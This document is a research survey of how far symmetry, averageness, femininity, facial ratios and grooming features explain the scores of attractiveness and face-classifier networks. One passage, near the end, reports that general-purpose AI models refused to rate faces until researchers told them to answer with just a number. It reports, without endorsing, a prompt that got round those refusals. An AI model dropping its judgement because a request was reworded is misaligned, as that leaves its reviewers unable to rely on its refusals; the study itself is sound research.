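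The gap also depends on how many measurements are used. *Learning to see people like people* (Song, Atalla and colleagues, 2017) predicted 40 social judgments, including attractiveness, friendliness and trustworthiness, for 2,222 photographs of American adults. Its 4,592 measurements included the distance and slope between every pair of 68 landmarks, along with skin smoothness and skin colour. On traits closely tied to expression, such as "happy", these measurements did as well as features from a deep network, or slightly better. On the other traits, the network's advantage averaged only about 0.04 in correlation. These averages may not apply to attractiveness in particular, but they suggest that measurements can come close to a network if there are enough of them, though a list of 4,592 is not a short explanation.

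### What the gap leaves open

It is tempting to conclude from the table that the ratios account for 45/81, or 56%, of what the best network does. That is only one possibility. Both figures describe agreement with people, whereas coverage concerns the network's own output. Write $r_{RH}$ for the correlation between the ratio model and the human ratings, $r_{NH}$ for the one between the network and the human ratings, and $r_{RN}$ for the highest correlation that any combination of the ratios, within the same type of regression, can achieve with the network's output. The first two correlations restrict the third to the range

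$$r_{RH}\,r_{NH}\pm\sqrt{(1-r_{RH}^2)(1-r_{NH}^2)}$$

With 0.674 and 0.900, the range runs from 0.28 to 0.93. Squaring these gives a coverage of anything from 8% to 86%.

The true coverage depends on how the network's errors relate to the ratios. If human ratings equal the network's output plus something unrelated to the ratios, such as a liking for a hairstyle that the network missed, coverage is 56%. If instead the network's output is a rescaled human rating plus errors unrelated to the ratios, coverage is 0.45 × 0.81, or 36%. Coverage could be higher than both figures if the network relies on jaw width more than people do, and lower than both if it ignores proportions and predicts attractiveness mostly from skin.

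The upper limit implies that at least 14% of the variance in this network's output comes from something other than the 18 ratios, so the output can't be just a restatement of them. Narrowing the range further would require regressing the network's scores on the ratios, which can be computed from the landmarks in the dataset. No published study seems to have reported such a regression.

The closest substitute is a network that Rao and colleagues designed so that its ratings can be broken down into parts. It splits a portrait into facial shape, skin, hair, lighting, background, expression and head pose. A separate small network scores each part, and the rating is a weighted sum of the seven scores. On SCUT-FBP5500, this sum has a correlation of 0.890 with human ratings, compared with 0.937 for a leading network without such restrictions.

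To compare the parts, Rao and colleagues measured how far each part's contribution typically differs from its average. Skin made up 34% of the total deviation, hair 21%, facial shape 18%, background 11%, expression 8%, lighting 7% and pose under 1%. These percentages are not shares of variance. Within each of the four groups, background made up only 0.8% to 6%, so much of its 11% reflects differences between the groups' photographs.

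The seven scores reproduce the network's output exactly because the output is defined as their sum. Most of the scores come from separate image networks, so someone who learns that skin contributed a lot still doesn't know whether smoothness, tone or blemishes mattered. The training used labels from a language model, GPT-5.5, to steer each score towards its intended meaning. When 20 adults compared pairs of faces, their choices supported the scores for shape, skin and hair but agreed only weakly with the score for expression. The ranking is still interesting because the 18 ratios describe only shape, which ranks third here.

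### Symmetry, averageness and femininity

Psychologists have long studied a shorter list of features than the 18 ratios, usually symmetry, averageness (how close a face is to the average of many faces) and sexual dimorphism (how feminine or masculine a face is).

*Comparing theory-driven and data-driven attractiveness models using images of real women's faces* (Holzleitner, Lee and colleagues, 2019) tested this list on photographs of 594 women studying at the University of Glasgow. The women removed their makeup and posed under identical lighting, and the researchers masked their hair and clothing. Sixteen men and sixteen women rated every face. The researchers fitted separate models for asymmetry, averageness, sexual dimorphism, body mass index and "sparseness", an estimate of how few cells in the brain's visual cortex would need to respond strongly to represent the picture. Another model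 combined all of these traits except asymmetry.

The last of their seven models started from the pictures and used no theory of beauty. It used principal component analysis, which finds the main ways a set of faces varies, to describe each face with 12 numbers for shape and 60 for colour.

Each trait alone predicted the ratings poorly, while the combined model did much better. Sparseness was the best single predictor, followed by body mass index, sexual dimorphism, averageness and asymmetry. When the researchers fitted the models to all the faces, the named traits explained 34.4% of the variance and the 72 components explained 55.6%. Together they explained 62.7%, of which 7.2 points were unique to the traits and 28.4 to the components.

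The advantage of the components almost disappeared on faces that were not used to fit the models. In cross-validation, the model with a handful of combined traits had a typical error of 0.47, and the model with 72 components, each with a linear and a quadratic term, had a typical error of 0.46. The ratings had a standard deviation of 0.57, so the models explained roughly 32% and 35% of the variance. Holzleitner and colleagues point out that the components still did better in all 100 resamples on a standard measure of fit that penalises extra predictors.

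Some of those traits are not salient features, though. Nobody can see sparseness in a photograph, and the researchers calculated body mass index from measured weight and height. The components included some properties that people can name but that theories of attractiveness seldom emphasise, such as how elongated a face is, how large its features are relative to the face, its skin tone, and how strongly the features contrast with the skin.

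The study followed up earlier work by Said and Todorov on computer-generated faces. In that work, averageness and sexual dimorphism explained 37% of the variance in ratings of women but 4% in ratings of men. Said and Todorov's data-driven model explained 62% for women and 71% for men. So a short list of features can predict ratings tolerably well for one group and hardly at all for another.

Lee, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the three classic traits in *Further evidence that averageness and femininity, rather than symmetry and masculinity, predict facial attractiveness judgments*. They used photographs of 50 white men and 50 white women, and 400 people each rated either the men or the women on a seven-point scale. The researchers measured shape from 132 landmarks and put all three traits into one model, so each estimate describes what a trait adds when the other two stay fixed.

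A face that was one standard deviation more distinctive, meaning further from the average, scored 0.26 points lower. A woman's face that was one standard deviation more masculine scored 0.54 points lower, while for men masculinity made almost no difference (0.01 points). More asymmetrical faces scored 0.09 points lower, but this difference was not statistically significant.

The sample was only 100 faces, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 0.23 points to a gain of 0.04, so a modest preference for symmetry is still possible. Earlier studies that separated the traits disagree. One found an independent effect of symmetry for Japanese men but not for Japanese women, while studies of Vietnamese faces and of an ethnically diverse set found none. Averageness predicted attractiveness in all of them. Since symmetrical faces also tend to be closer to average, older studies that correlated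 symmetry alone with attractiveness may have attributed an effect of averageness to symmetry. Lee and colleagues described even the effects they did find as "quite weak".

### Cues people can use and cues they do use

Many studies reporting a strong preference for symmetry or masculinity edited a face, for example to make it more symmetrical, and asked people which version they preferred. These effects are often much smaller, or absent, when people rate unedited photographs. Lee and colleagues report a proposed explanation, which is that editing shows which features people can use to form an impression, but people may not use those features when faces differ in many ways at once.

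In image classifiers too, the effect of changing a feature differs from its coverage, which is the share of the variance in scores that it explains. Suppose that removing all of a face's asymmetry raises a network's score by 0.3 points, a noticeable effect when comparing edited pictures. But suppose natural faces differ so little in symmetry that one standard deviation of symmetry changes the score by only 0.05 points, while the scores have a standard deviation of 0.7. Symmetry then covers (0.05/0.7)², or about 0.5%, of the variance. The network can use symmetry even though symmetry explains almost none of the difference in scores between real faces.

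Ratings of natural faces have the opposite weakness. Lee and colleagues measured only the shape of the face, so the apparent effect of an average shape could partly be due to clear skin or a healthy weight. Ruling this out requires editing the faces while staying within the range in which real faces vary.

### Lipstick, noses and other predicted attributes

Measuring thousands of faces by hand is slow, so Liu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Beauty via Deep Facial Features*, used software to label facial features. They passed each photograph through a face-recognition network and trained 40 classifiers on its output, one for each attribute in CelebA, the celebrity collection from the previous section. The classifiers averaged 85% accuracy. The researchers then applied them to two sets of faces with attractiveness ratings, one of 799 women and one of 2,222 American adults (the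 same photographs that Song and colleagues used), and correlated each predicted attribute with the ratings.

In the pooled data, predicted lipstick had a correlation of 0.122 with attractiveness, heavy makeup 0.104, high cheekbones 0.043, a big nose −0.047 and "male" −0.081. With 3,000 faces, even correlations this small are all statistically significant, but lipstick explains only 1.5% of the variance in the ratings and a big nose 0.2%.

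These low correlations reflect the measurements as much as they reflect beauty. One of the 40 attributes is "attractive", and a good classifier for it should track the attractiveness ratings closely, but its correlation was only 0.151. Some of the loss comes from reducing a graded quality to yes or no, but this lowers a correlation by only about a fifth when the quality is normally distributed and split in the middle. The rest probably comes from classification errors, the change from celebrity portraits to ordinary faces, and differences between what "attractive" meant to the people who labeled CelebA and to the people who rated these faces. Since even the "attractive" attribute reaches only 0.151, a correlation of 0.122 for lipstick can't show that lipstick is unimportant.

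The pooled figures may also be too weak because the two sets of ratings use scales that run in opposite directions. For the 799 women, 1 means attractive and 3 unattractive, while on the American scale 5 is the most attractive. Liu and colleagues standardised the scores before merging the sets, but they do not say that they reversed one of the scales. If they did not, real effects in the two sets would partly cancel. Among the 799 women alone, lipstick has a correlation of 0.245 with attractiveness after accounting for the scale's direction, twice the pooled value.

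The names of the attributes can also mislead. All 799 faces are women's, yet the classifiers labeled some of them "male", and this label had a correlation of 0.206 with being less attractive. Liu and colleagues interpret the label as a sign of masculine features. It could equally reflect short hair or a lack of makeup, because a classifier trained on celebrities can use anything that separates men from women in their photographs. Similarly, "lipstick" may reflect makeup in general.

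Liu and colleagues also used StarGAN, a network that edits one attribute of a photograph, to alter pictures of 50 celebrities. It added heavy makeup, lipstick or a big nose, changed a man into a woman, or made the person older. Crowdworkers saw each edited picture next to its original and chose the better-looking one, making 10,000 judgments in total. They favoured heavy makeup most, then the change from male to female, then lipstick. The bigger nose and the older face came last, with no significant difference between them.

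The directions match the correlations, but the order differs slightly, since lipstick had the highest correlation of the three favoured edits and came third here. StarGAN may also have smoothed the skin or enlarged the eyes while adding makeup. The judges were people, so the experiment concerns cues that people can use and gives no direct evidence about a network that predicts attractiveness.

### Disagreement between raters

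No model can predict an average rating perfectly if the average itself is partly a matter of chance, so some of the unexplained variance might come from the raters. The size of this effect depends on how many people rated each face. If $\rho$ is the reliability of a single person's ratings, the average of *k* people has a reliability of

$$\rho_k=\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

Holzleitner and colleagues found a reliability of 0.30 for a single rater, which gives 0.93 for the average of their 32 raters. A model that perfectly predicted the average rating of an infinitely large panel could explain at most 93% of the variance in the 32 raters' averages, and its correlation with them could not exceed 0.96, the square root of 0.93.

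With 60 raters and the same level of agreement, the limit rises to 96% of the variance. Xie and colleagues found even better agreement in the predecessor of SCUT-FBP5500, where about 70 people rated each face. When they randomly split the raters into two groups, the groups' average ratings correlated at 0.97. Chance in the ratings could therefore explain a good part of the variance that the best networks fail to predict on SCUT-FBP5500, but very little of why the 18 ratios predict only 45%.

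Song and colleagues found that on all 40 traits their model agreed with people better than people agreed with each other. The same formula explains how a model can do this without judging faces better than people do. Each face had 15 ratings, and the researchers measured human agreement by comparing the average of seven raters with the average of the other eight. At a single-rater reliability of 0.30, these averages would correlate only 0.76, because both are noisy. A perfect model adds no noise and is compared with the average of all 15 ratings, so its correlation could reach 0.93.

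The limit is much lower for predicting one person's taste. If a rater shares only 30% of the variance with the common view, even a complete account of average attractiveness explains just 30% of the variance in that person's ratings. Some of the rest is consistent personal taste. When Xie and colleagues asked 20 raters to score the faces again one and two weeks later, each person's ratings had an average correlation of 0.73 with their own earlier ones.

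In *Modeling individual preferences reveals that face beauty is not universally perceived across cultures*, Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2021) modeled individual men's tastes in women's faces. Forty young men from Western Europe and 40 from East Asia each rated 1,950 computer-generated faces, and a regression for each man estimated which changes in shape and complexion raised his ratings. Differences between individual men explained about as much of the variation between these models as the averages for the groups of men and faces did.

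The shared preferences did not fit the classic list well either. Zhan and colleagues found that the direction of change that makes a face more attractive was quite different from the one that makes it more feminine, and that the most attractive features lay more than 1.5 standard deviations from the average. This need not contradict the finding that average faces score higher, because most ways of being unusual may make a face less attractive while a few make it more so. A single measure of distance from the average doesn't distinguish between them. Averaging the ratings removes most of the personal differences, so an attractiveness network trained on averaged ratings should be easier to describe with a short list than any one rater's preferences.

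### Features that depend on each other

A list also falls short if the effect of one feature depends on another. A wide mouth may suit a wide face and look odd on a narrow one. If *m* is the width of the mouth and *w* the width of the face, both standardised, a simple rule for this is

$$\text{score}=-(m-w)^2=-m^2-w^2+2mw$$

The last term is an interaction. A regression that adds separate effects of *m* and *w* can't represent this interaction, so it would underestimate how much the two measurements explain together.

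Ibáñez-Berganza, Amico and Loreto (2019), in *Subjectivity and complexity of facial attractiveness*, looked for such dependencies by letting 95 people design their favorite version of a face. Everyone started from the same portrait and could change only 11 distances between landmarks, while skin and lighting stayed fixed. Over ten rounds, people chose between pairs of faces, and a program generated new faces from the ones they chose. In 79% of comparisons, two final faces by the same person were more similar than two by different people.

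The distances in these favorite faces were correlated. Wider faces also tended to have wider mouths, wider jaws and more space between the eyes. About a third of the correlations between coordinates were statistically significant, and Ibáñez-Berganza and colleagues conclude that adding up the effects of single coordinates cannot describe attractiveness satisfactorily.

The experiment is weaker evidence for this than it may seem. The correlations use one face per person, so they could arise because people who like wide faces also happen to like wide mouths, even if nobody's liking for one depends on the other. Telling the two explanations apart would require measuring correlations among the faces that a single person finds attractive, which the researchers list as future work.

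A follow-up on the same faces, *Unsupervised inference approach to facial attractiveness* (2019), fitted statistical models of how the landmarks vary together. A model with only pairwise dependencies reproduced most of the patterns in the favorite faces, but telling faces designed by men from faces designed by women seemed to require dependencies among three or more coordinates. With ten independent coordinates, a model that includes triplets has 10 parameters for single coordinates, 55 for pairs and 120 for triplets, so it takes many parameters to describe how a short list of features combines.

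The ratings in SCUT-FBP5500 give a rough idea of how much this matters for prediction. Linear regression adds up separate effects, while Gaussian regression also allows curves and interactions. With the same 18 ratios, switching from linear to Gaussian regression raised the explained variance from 35% to 45% for the whole dataset, but only from 46% to 50% for Asian women. Much of the larger gain may therefore come from differences between groups rather than from proportions that have to suit each other.

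The effects of broad parts of a portrait on its rating may depend on each other even less. When Rao and colleagues replaced the sum of seven scores with a single output that could combine the parts freely, the correlation with human ratings rose only from 0.890 to 0.893, a difference that chance could explain. Scores for shape, skin and hair can apparently be added with little loss of accuracy, at least when a separate network has already learned to score each one.

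## Whether attractiveness networks respond to symmetry, femininity and eye size

A network trained on people's ratings could learn to respond to symmetry, or it could produce similar scores in another way. Editing the photographs to change the symmetry of the faces and comparing the network's scores would test this directly.

### Feminine, masculine and symmetrical versions of 100 faces

In *Analyzing VGG-19's Bias in Facial Beauty Prediction*, Fernandes, Soares and Arantes (2024) retrained VGG-19, a convolutional network already trained to recognise objects, to predict attractiveness ratings. They used 6,848 rated portraits from four collections, about 80% of them from SCUT-FBP5500, and rescaled all the ratings to run from 0 to 1. On portraits held out for testing, the network's scores had a correlation of 0.86 with the human ratings.

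The researchers edited photographs of 50 men and 50 women from a fifth collection, the Face Research Lab London Set. Everyone in the photographs looked straight at the camera with a neutral expression. To feminise or masculinise a face, the researchers shifted its shape by 50% towards the average of 30 women's or 30 men's faces. To make a face symmetrical, they replaced one half of the photograph with a mirror image of the other. The network scored six versions of every face: the original, feminised and masculinised shapes, each with and without mirroring.

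Fernandes and colleagues expected higher scores for masculinised men, feminised women, and symmetrical faces of both sexes. The table shows which differences were statistically reliable.

| Comparison | Women's faces | Men's faces |
|---|---|---|
| Feminised against masculinised | Feminised higher | Feminised higher |
| Feminised against original shape | Higher only among mirrored faces | Higher |
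| Masculinised against original shape | Lower only among unmirrored faces | No difference |
| Mirrored against unmirrored, original shape | No difference | No difference |
| Mirrored against unmirrored, edited shape | Mirrored higher | No difference |

The first hypothesis failed for men, whose feminised faces scored higher than their masculinised ones. The second held only for women's faces that the researchers had already feminised or masculinised. In the most direct test of symmetry, where they mirrored a face and changed nothing else, the score didn't reliably change for either sex.

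The symmetry effect was reliable in women but not in men. This doesn't show that the network responds to symmetry only in women, because the two effects could be similar in size. Fernandes and colleagues also describe an interaction between sex and femininity, but their test of it fell just short of significance (p = 0.066).

How to interpret the result for masculinised men depends on how the software edited their faces, which the paper leaves unclear. If it moved each face halfway towards the average man, the faces became more average but, taken together, no more masculine, so it is unsurprising that their scores stayed the same. If it instead added half the difference between the average man and the average woman, the faces did become more masculine. Either way, the feminised and masculinised versions of one face differ mainly in femininity, so that comparison is the safest in the table.

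Besides moving the features, mirroring also copies skin, hair and lighting from one side of the face to the other, and if the head is slightly turned, it makes the whole face wider or narrower. Fernandes and colleagues cite a study by Jones and Jaeger in which symmetrical skin texture helped predict women's attractiveness but symmetrical shape did not. The higher scores for mirrored women's faces could therefore be due to more symmetrical skin texture.

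### How far the scores moved

The shifts were small. Feminised faces scored between 0.01 and 0.02 higher than masculinised ones on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. The network's typical error in predicting human ratings was 0.10. The paper reports standardised effects of 0.9 to 1.3, which would normally count as large, but these compare the shift with the small variation left after each face's average is removed. Compared with the spread of all the scores, the shift is about 0.3 standard deviations.

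Together, the person's sex and the two edits explained 33% of the variance in the scores. The reported test statistics imply that sex accounts for about 30 percentage points of this, the femininity edit for about 1.5 and mirroring for less than 1. The last two figures depend partly on how strongly the researchers edited the faces, so they don't carry over to unedited photographs. Giving each face its own baseline raised the explained variance to 93%. The extra 60 points come from stable differences between faces that neither sex nor the edits explain.

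Sex is also a label for many visible differences. Unedited images of women scored about 0.06 higher than unedited images of men. If the effect of shape is proportional, shape can account for only about a quarter or a half of this gap, depending on which kind of edit the software made. The rest must come from features the edit didn't change, such as hair and skin.

The findings also come from faces unlike most of the training data. The correlation of 0.86 was measured on new portraits from the four training collections, and Fernandes and colleagues note that predictors trained on SCUT-FBP5500 have done poorly on other collections.

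Earlier studies found a larger role for symmetry and proportions. According to Fernandes and colleagues, Kagian and colleagues (2008) found that a machine predictor favoured averaged and symmetrical faces, and models trained on facial measurements have shown the same bias towards symmetry. A model that receives only measurements has no information about skin or hair, so symmetry may well affect its scores more than it affects VGG-19's. Tong, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Putative ratios of facial attractiveness in a deep neural network*, concluded that a deep network can learn supposedly ideal facial ratios as key features, but that doesn't establish how much of the score the ratios account for.

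### Large eyes or the skin beneath them

Sano and Kawabata's (2023) study of face shape and heat maps, *A computational approach to investigating facial attractiveness factors using geometric morphometric analysis*, covered eye size, which was not edited in the London faces. They began with the 86 landmarks on each face in SCUT-FBP5500 and analysed Asian men, Asian women, white men and white women separately. In all four groups, faces with higher ratings tended to have larger eyes, longer and narrower noses, more angular outlines and higher eyebrows.

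The paper reports that these models explained 3.65% to 5.19% of the variance, which is easy to misread as the contribution of face shape to attractiveness. The regression ran the other way, predicting shape from the ratings, so the percentages are shares of the variance in face shape. Suppose shape consists of *J* independent measurements with equal variance, and $r_j$ is the correlation between measurement *j* and the ratings. Then

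$$\text{share of shape explained by ratings}=\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}r_j^2,\qquad \text{share of ratings explained by shape}=\sum_{j=1}^{J}r_j^2$$

If there are 20 such measurements and the ratings depend entirely on eye size, the ratings explain 5% of the variance in shape, while shape explains 100% of the variance in ratings. Landmark positions on real faces are correlated, so multiplying the published figures won't convert one kind of percentage into the other. But Sano and Kawabata's finding that ratings explain 4.42% of the variance in the shape of Asian women's faces is compatible with the previous section's result that 18 ratios explain 46% to 50% of the variance in ratings of Asian women.

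They then trained a separate convolutional network for each group. They aligned the faces and cropped them to an oval, which removed the background and much of the hair. Networks with six convolutional layers did better than those with two or four. The table gives their correlations with human ratings, first on new faces from the same group and then on faces of the same sex from the other racial group.

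| Network trained on | Same group | Other racial group |
|---|---|---|
| Asian men | 0.85 | 0.27 |
| White men | 0.70 | 0.28 |
| Asian women | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| White women | 0.80 | 0.30 |

The network trained on Asian men explains about 72% of the variance in ratings of other Asian men but only 7% for white men. Part of the drop may be due to shorter training, because the networks in the second column went through their training images 100 times instead of 500. The small number of white faces, fewer than 600 of each sex, could have hurt the networks trained on them, but it can't explain why the network trained on 1,952 Asian men predicted ratings of white men so poorly. Sano and Kawabata suggest that the networks learned different features for each group. Differences in lighting or image quality between the two sets of photographs could also contribute. A list of features that describes one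 of these networks well may therefore be of little use for predicting how it would rank faces from the other group.

Sano and Kawabata made Grad-CAM heat maps to see which parts of a face mattered, and averaged them over 100 faces at a time. For men, the maps centred on the eyes, eyebrows, mouth and chin, although for highly rated white men they spread over the whole face. For women, the brightest area was the skin under the eyes, and for Asian women the forehead was bright too. Maps were generally stronger for faces with higher ratings. This is partly to be expected, because Grad-CAM leaves out anything that lowers a score, such as a blemish.

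The shape analysis therefore identifies the eyes themselves as important, while the heat maps for women highlight the skin beneath them. The results differ partly because landmarks contain no information about skin, colour or makeup, all of which a network can use. Sano and Kawabata think the contrast in brightness between the eyes and the surrounding skin may be important, and note that many of the women wore makeup. Makeup on the skin can also make eyes look larger.

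The two results may also overlap more than they seem to. A larger eye extends further down the face, and a coarse heat map can easily place the evidence for it on the skin below. But the shape analysis only shows which features correlate with high ratings, so large eyes could accompany some other quality that both the raters and the network respond to.

Sano and Kawabata had the material for a better test. They warped faces towards the shapes associated with high and low ratings, by two standard deviations in each direction, and Japanese participants rated the faces higher as their shape moved in the attractive direction. The researchers also ran warped faces through the networks, but reported only heat maps for them, not scores. The maps changed little between the unattractive and attractive shapes, though the highlighted area tended to narrow slightly in men, but the scores could still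 have differed a great deal.

The warp changed the eyes, nose, outline and eyebrows together, so even with scores, the test could not have separated their effects. Neither Sano and Kawabata nor Fernandes and colleagues changed eye size on its own.

### Templates built from random noise

Edits test features that somebody has already thought of. Reverse correlation instead adds random patterns to a face and records which ones change the judgment. In the version that *Culture-free perceptual invariant for trustworthiness* applied to people's judgments of trustworthiness and attractiveness, participants saw two copies of the same face with different noise and chose one. The chosen patterns are then averaged and added to the original face:

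$$\text{template}=b+\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}n_i$$

Here *b* is the original face, $n_i$ is the noise pattern chosen in trial *i* and *N* is the number of trials. If people tend to choose copies in which the noise darkens the eyes, the template will have darker eyes than the original face.

The same procedure works on a network, with its output replacing the person's choice. *Implementation-Independent Representation for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks and Humans in Processing Faces* describes the setup for a network that classifies gender. The researchers blended an average woman's face into an average man's in 500 steps and picked the face that the network classified least confidently, with a 54% probability of being female. Because this face is ambiguous, small changes can tip the classification. They then covered it with wavy patterns at five scales, from a coarse 2 cycles across the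 image to a fine 32.

Naito applied reverse correlation to attractiveness in an abstract in *The 15th Asia-Pacific Conference on Vision (APCV), 2019*. He trained a network on one person's taste in faces and found that the network's template correlated with that person's. The abstract doesn't report how strong the correlation was or name any facial features. The result suggests that a network can learn something of an individual's taste, but someone would still have to judge from the template whether a dark area means larger eyes, eyeliner or heavier brows.

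Templates can also miss features whose effects depend on each other. If a network only multiplied each pixel by a weight and added up the results, the average of many chosen noise patterns would resemble the pattern of weights. But under the rule from the previous section, the score is −(*m* − *w*)², which depends only on how closely the mouth width *m* matches the face width *w*. Starting from a face where the two match, widening the mouth lowers the score exactly as much as narrowing it by the same amount. The chosen patterns therefore cancel out when averaged, and the template shows no change in either the mouth or the face.

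### An orthodontic predictor without an explanation

Named features would be useful to orthodontists, who need to know which changes to a face would matter. Perdikaris, Makrygiannakis and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on the 1,500 white faces in SCUT-FBP5500 for *Artificial intelligence for facial attractiveness assessment in orthodontics* (September 2026). Its average error was 0.215 points on the five-point attractiveness scale. The error was 0.201 for men and 0.228 for women, but the difference was not statistically significant. The error varied more with the rating, from 0.156 for faces rated between 2.55 and 2.77 to 0.294 for those between 3.02 and 3.63.

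The researchers used no explanation method. They say the network cannot show which anatomical traits contributed most to a prediction, and they recommend heat maps and occlusion tests, which cover part of the image and measure the change in the output, for future work. One component of their network learns to weight some feature maps more than others, but these weights apply to internal features that nobody has named.

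The training procedure gives a few hints about what the network can respond to. The researchers randomly flipped half of the training images from left to right, which encourages the network to give a face and its mirror image the same score. This makes it less likely to respond to which side of a jaw is larger, but it can still respond to how much the two sides differ. They also varied brightness and contrast by up to 10%, which discourages it from relying on small differences in lighting. It is unknown whether the network responds to symmetry, or to a change in the chin or teeth that an orthodontist could make.

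### General-purpose models rating the London faces

People now also ask general-purpose multimodal AI models, which accept both text and images, to rate attractiveness, although these models were not trained specifically to rate faces. In *Beauty is in the AI of the beholder*, Grandas, Cely-Acosta and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.20 on all 102 faces in the London set, 100 of which Fernandes and colleagues had edited. The study is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. It comes from Qoves, a company that sells personalised beauty advice, and all the authors work for the company or its affiliates, or hold shares in it.

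The models rated each face from 1 to 7 in a separate request, so earlier ratings could not affect later ones. Because a model's rating of the same photograph can vary, the researchers averaged enough repeated ratings for an expected reliability of at least 0.95. This took 6 runs for Claude and GPT, 9 for Gemini and 41 for Grok, whose single ratings had a reliability of only 0.32.

The rank correlation with the average rating from 2,513 people was 0.74 to 0.76 for Claude, GPT and Gemini, and 0.58 for Grok. An individual person's ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.59 with everyone else's, but this comparison favours the models, because each person rated a face only once while the models' ratings are averages. The models' average ratings were also higher, ranging from 4.41 to 5.21, compared with 3.02 for people.

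Grandas and colleagues tested whether the sex, age and ethnicity of the faces predicted the ratings. Only age had a significant effect in people and in all four models. People's ratings fell by about 0.04 points for each year of age. Grok's decline was slightly weaker, and it was the only one that differed significantly from people's.

If GPT's ratings change with age at the same rate as human ratings, age would explain roughly 18% of their variance. The ages had a standard deviation of 7.1 years, so the human slope of 0.04 corresponds to 0.28 points. GPT's ratings had a standard deviation of 0.66, so the estimated share is (0.28/0.66)². The confidence interval for the human slope, 0.02 to 0.05, gives a range of 5% to 29%, so most of the variance would remain unexplained.

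A model can evidently rank faces much as people do while giving sex far less weight, so agreement with people doesn't mean that it relies on the same features. People's ratings of men's faces were 0.65 points lower than their ratings of women's, after adjustment for age and ethnicity. The gap was 0.22 points for GPT and Claude and was not significant for Gemini or Grok.

Trained predictors can differ from these models in the same way. In Fernandes and colleagues' VGG-19, the gap between unedited photographs of women and men was roughly one standard deviation of the network's scores. For GPT, the gap was about a third of a standard deviation on nearly the same photographs.

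Grandas and colleagues speculate that training on human feedback may have taught the models to play down differences by sex and ethnicity but not by age. Some models refused to rate faces until the researchers told them to respond only with a number, and Claude still refused 10 of 612 requests. The ratings may therefore partly reflect what a model has learned is acceptable to say about someone's looks. If so, a feature could influence how the model processes a face but have little effect on its rating.

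The study did not measure symmetry, femininity or eye size, so it does not show whether these models respond to any of them. The VGG-19 experiment used the same photographs, so its edited faces could readily be used to test whether the models respond to symmetry and femininity.

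## Age, gender and identity classifiers explained with generated faces

Networks that generate images can automatically enlarge the eyes in a thousand photographs without changing anything else, which is hard to do by hand even in one. *Explaining in Style* (Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2021) uses such a network to explain classifiers of perceived age and perceived gender. Its system, StylEx, also searches for the features worth editing, so researchers don't need to guess beforehand that eye size or glasses matter. The results are the strongest evidence that a few nameable features can change a face classifier's output.

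### Training a generator around a classifier

StylEx builds on StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network. Its generator draws images, while a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish them from real photographs. The generator learns to produce images that the discriminator mistakes for real ones. A long list of numbers called style coordinates controls what the generator draws. Earlier research found that a single coordinate often controls a single visible property.

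Lang and colleagues added an encoder *E*, which turns a photograph *x* into a shorter list of numbers. The generator *G* receives this list together with the classifier's output *C*(*x*), converts both into style coordinates, and draws a reconstruction of the photograph, $x'=G[E(x),C(x)]$. Training adjusts the generator, the discriminator and the encoder to minimise the sum of four losses:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{adv}+\mathcal{L}_{reg}+\mathcal{L}_{rec}+\mathcal{L}_{cls}$$

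The first loss rewards realistic images, and the second keeps the generator's response to its inputs smooth. The third compares the reconstruction with the photograph, both pixel by pixel and with a measure of how similar they look, and checks that the encoder gives both the same numbers. The fourth compares what the classifier makes of them:

$$\mathcal{L}_{cls}=D_{KL}\big[C(x')\,\|\,C(x)\big]$$

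This quantity is 0 when the classifier assigns the same probabilities to both pictures, and it grows as the probabilities diverge. It therefore penalizes a generator that draws a convincing face but loses a detail the classifier depends on.

The next step is to find features that raise the classifier's score for "young". The program takes faces that the classifier labels "old" and moves every style coordinate up and down in each one. It picks the coordinate that raises the score most on average. It then sets aside the faces whose score rose by more than a chosen threshold, treating them as explained, and repeats the search on the rest. The program also discards coordinates that raise the average score whether they are moved up or down. Because the set of faces shrinks, the order of the final list doesn't exactly reflect each coordinate's importance for all faces.

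### The features on the list

The search returns numbered coordinates, which people then have to name. The supplement to *Explaining in Style* gives these names for the top eight of each classifier:

| Position | Perceived age | Perceived gender |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Skin pigmentation | Stubble |
| 2 | Eyebrow thickness | Moustache |
| 3 | Glasses | Lipstick |
| 4 | Dark or white hair | Eyebrow thickness |
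| 5 | Lip thickness and position | Nose width |
| 6 | Bangs | Eye makeup |
| 7 | Eye makeup | Bangs |
| 8 | White or dark facial hair | Raised eyebrows |

Many of these features relate to grooming. Glasses affect the age classification, perhaps because older people wore them more often in the training photographs. Lang and Mosseri (2022) stress in *Introducing StylEx* that the method "explains a classifier, not reality".

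Lang and colleagues tested whether people could recognise the top six features of each classifier. Participants watched two animations of the same coordinate changing in different faces, then chose which of two other animations showed the same change. They were right 98% of the time for age and 96% for gender, compared with 50% for guessing.

Another group described the most prominent change in one to four words. For all but one coordinate, the descriptions all had a word in common. All six people who saw the glasses coordinate mentioned glasses, but some wrote that the glasses got bigger and others that they got smaller, while the researchers had labeled the change as adding or removing glasses. All six used the word "teeth" for another coordinate, though none of the researchers' eight names for age includes teeth. They may have been looking at the coordinate that the researchers called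 "lip thickness and position". Anyone checking this feature in new photographs would have to decide whether to measure lips or teeth.

### How many labels flip

To test how much these features affect a classifier, Lang and colleagues changed up to ten of them in each of 1,000 randomly chosen images and counted how often the label switched. They also tried two simpler methods, both using an ordinary StyleGAN2 trained without the classifier. The first kept the original search. The second picked the coordinates whose values differed most between the two classes, without testing their effect on the classifier.

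| Classifier | Full StylEx | Search with ordinary generator | Coordinates that differ between classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived age | 93.9% | 93.0% | 16.9% |
| Perceived gender | 83.2% | 82.7% | 14.3% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 91.2% | 58.2% | 14.6% |
| Wild cat species | 66.7% | 18.9% | 11.8% |
| Cats or dogs | 25.0% | 15.7% | 1.0% |

The last column shows that features chosen by correlation can have little effect on the classifier. People could recognise these features fairly well (78% of answers were right for gender and 85% for age), and the features differed between the classes, but changing them rarely flipped a face's label. Almost all the improvement on faces came from choosing coordinates by their effect, and training the generator around the classifier added less than one percentage point.

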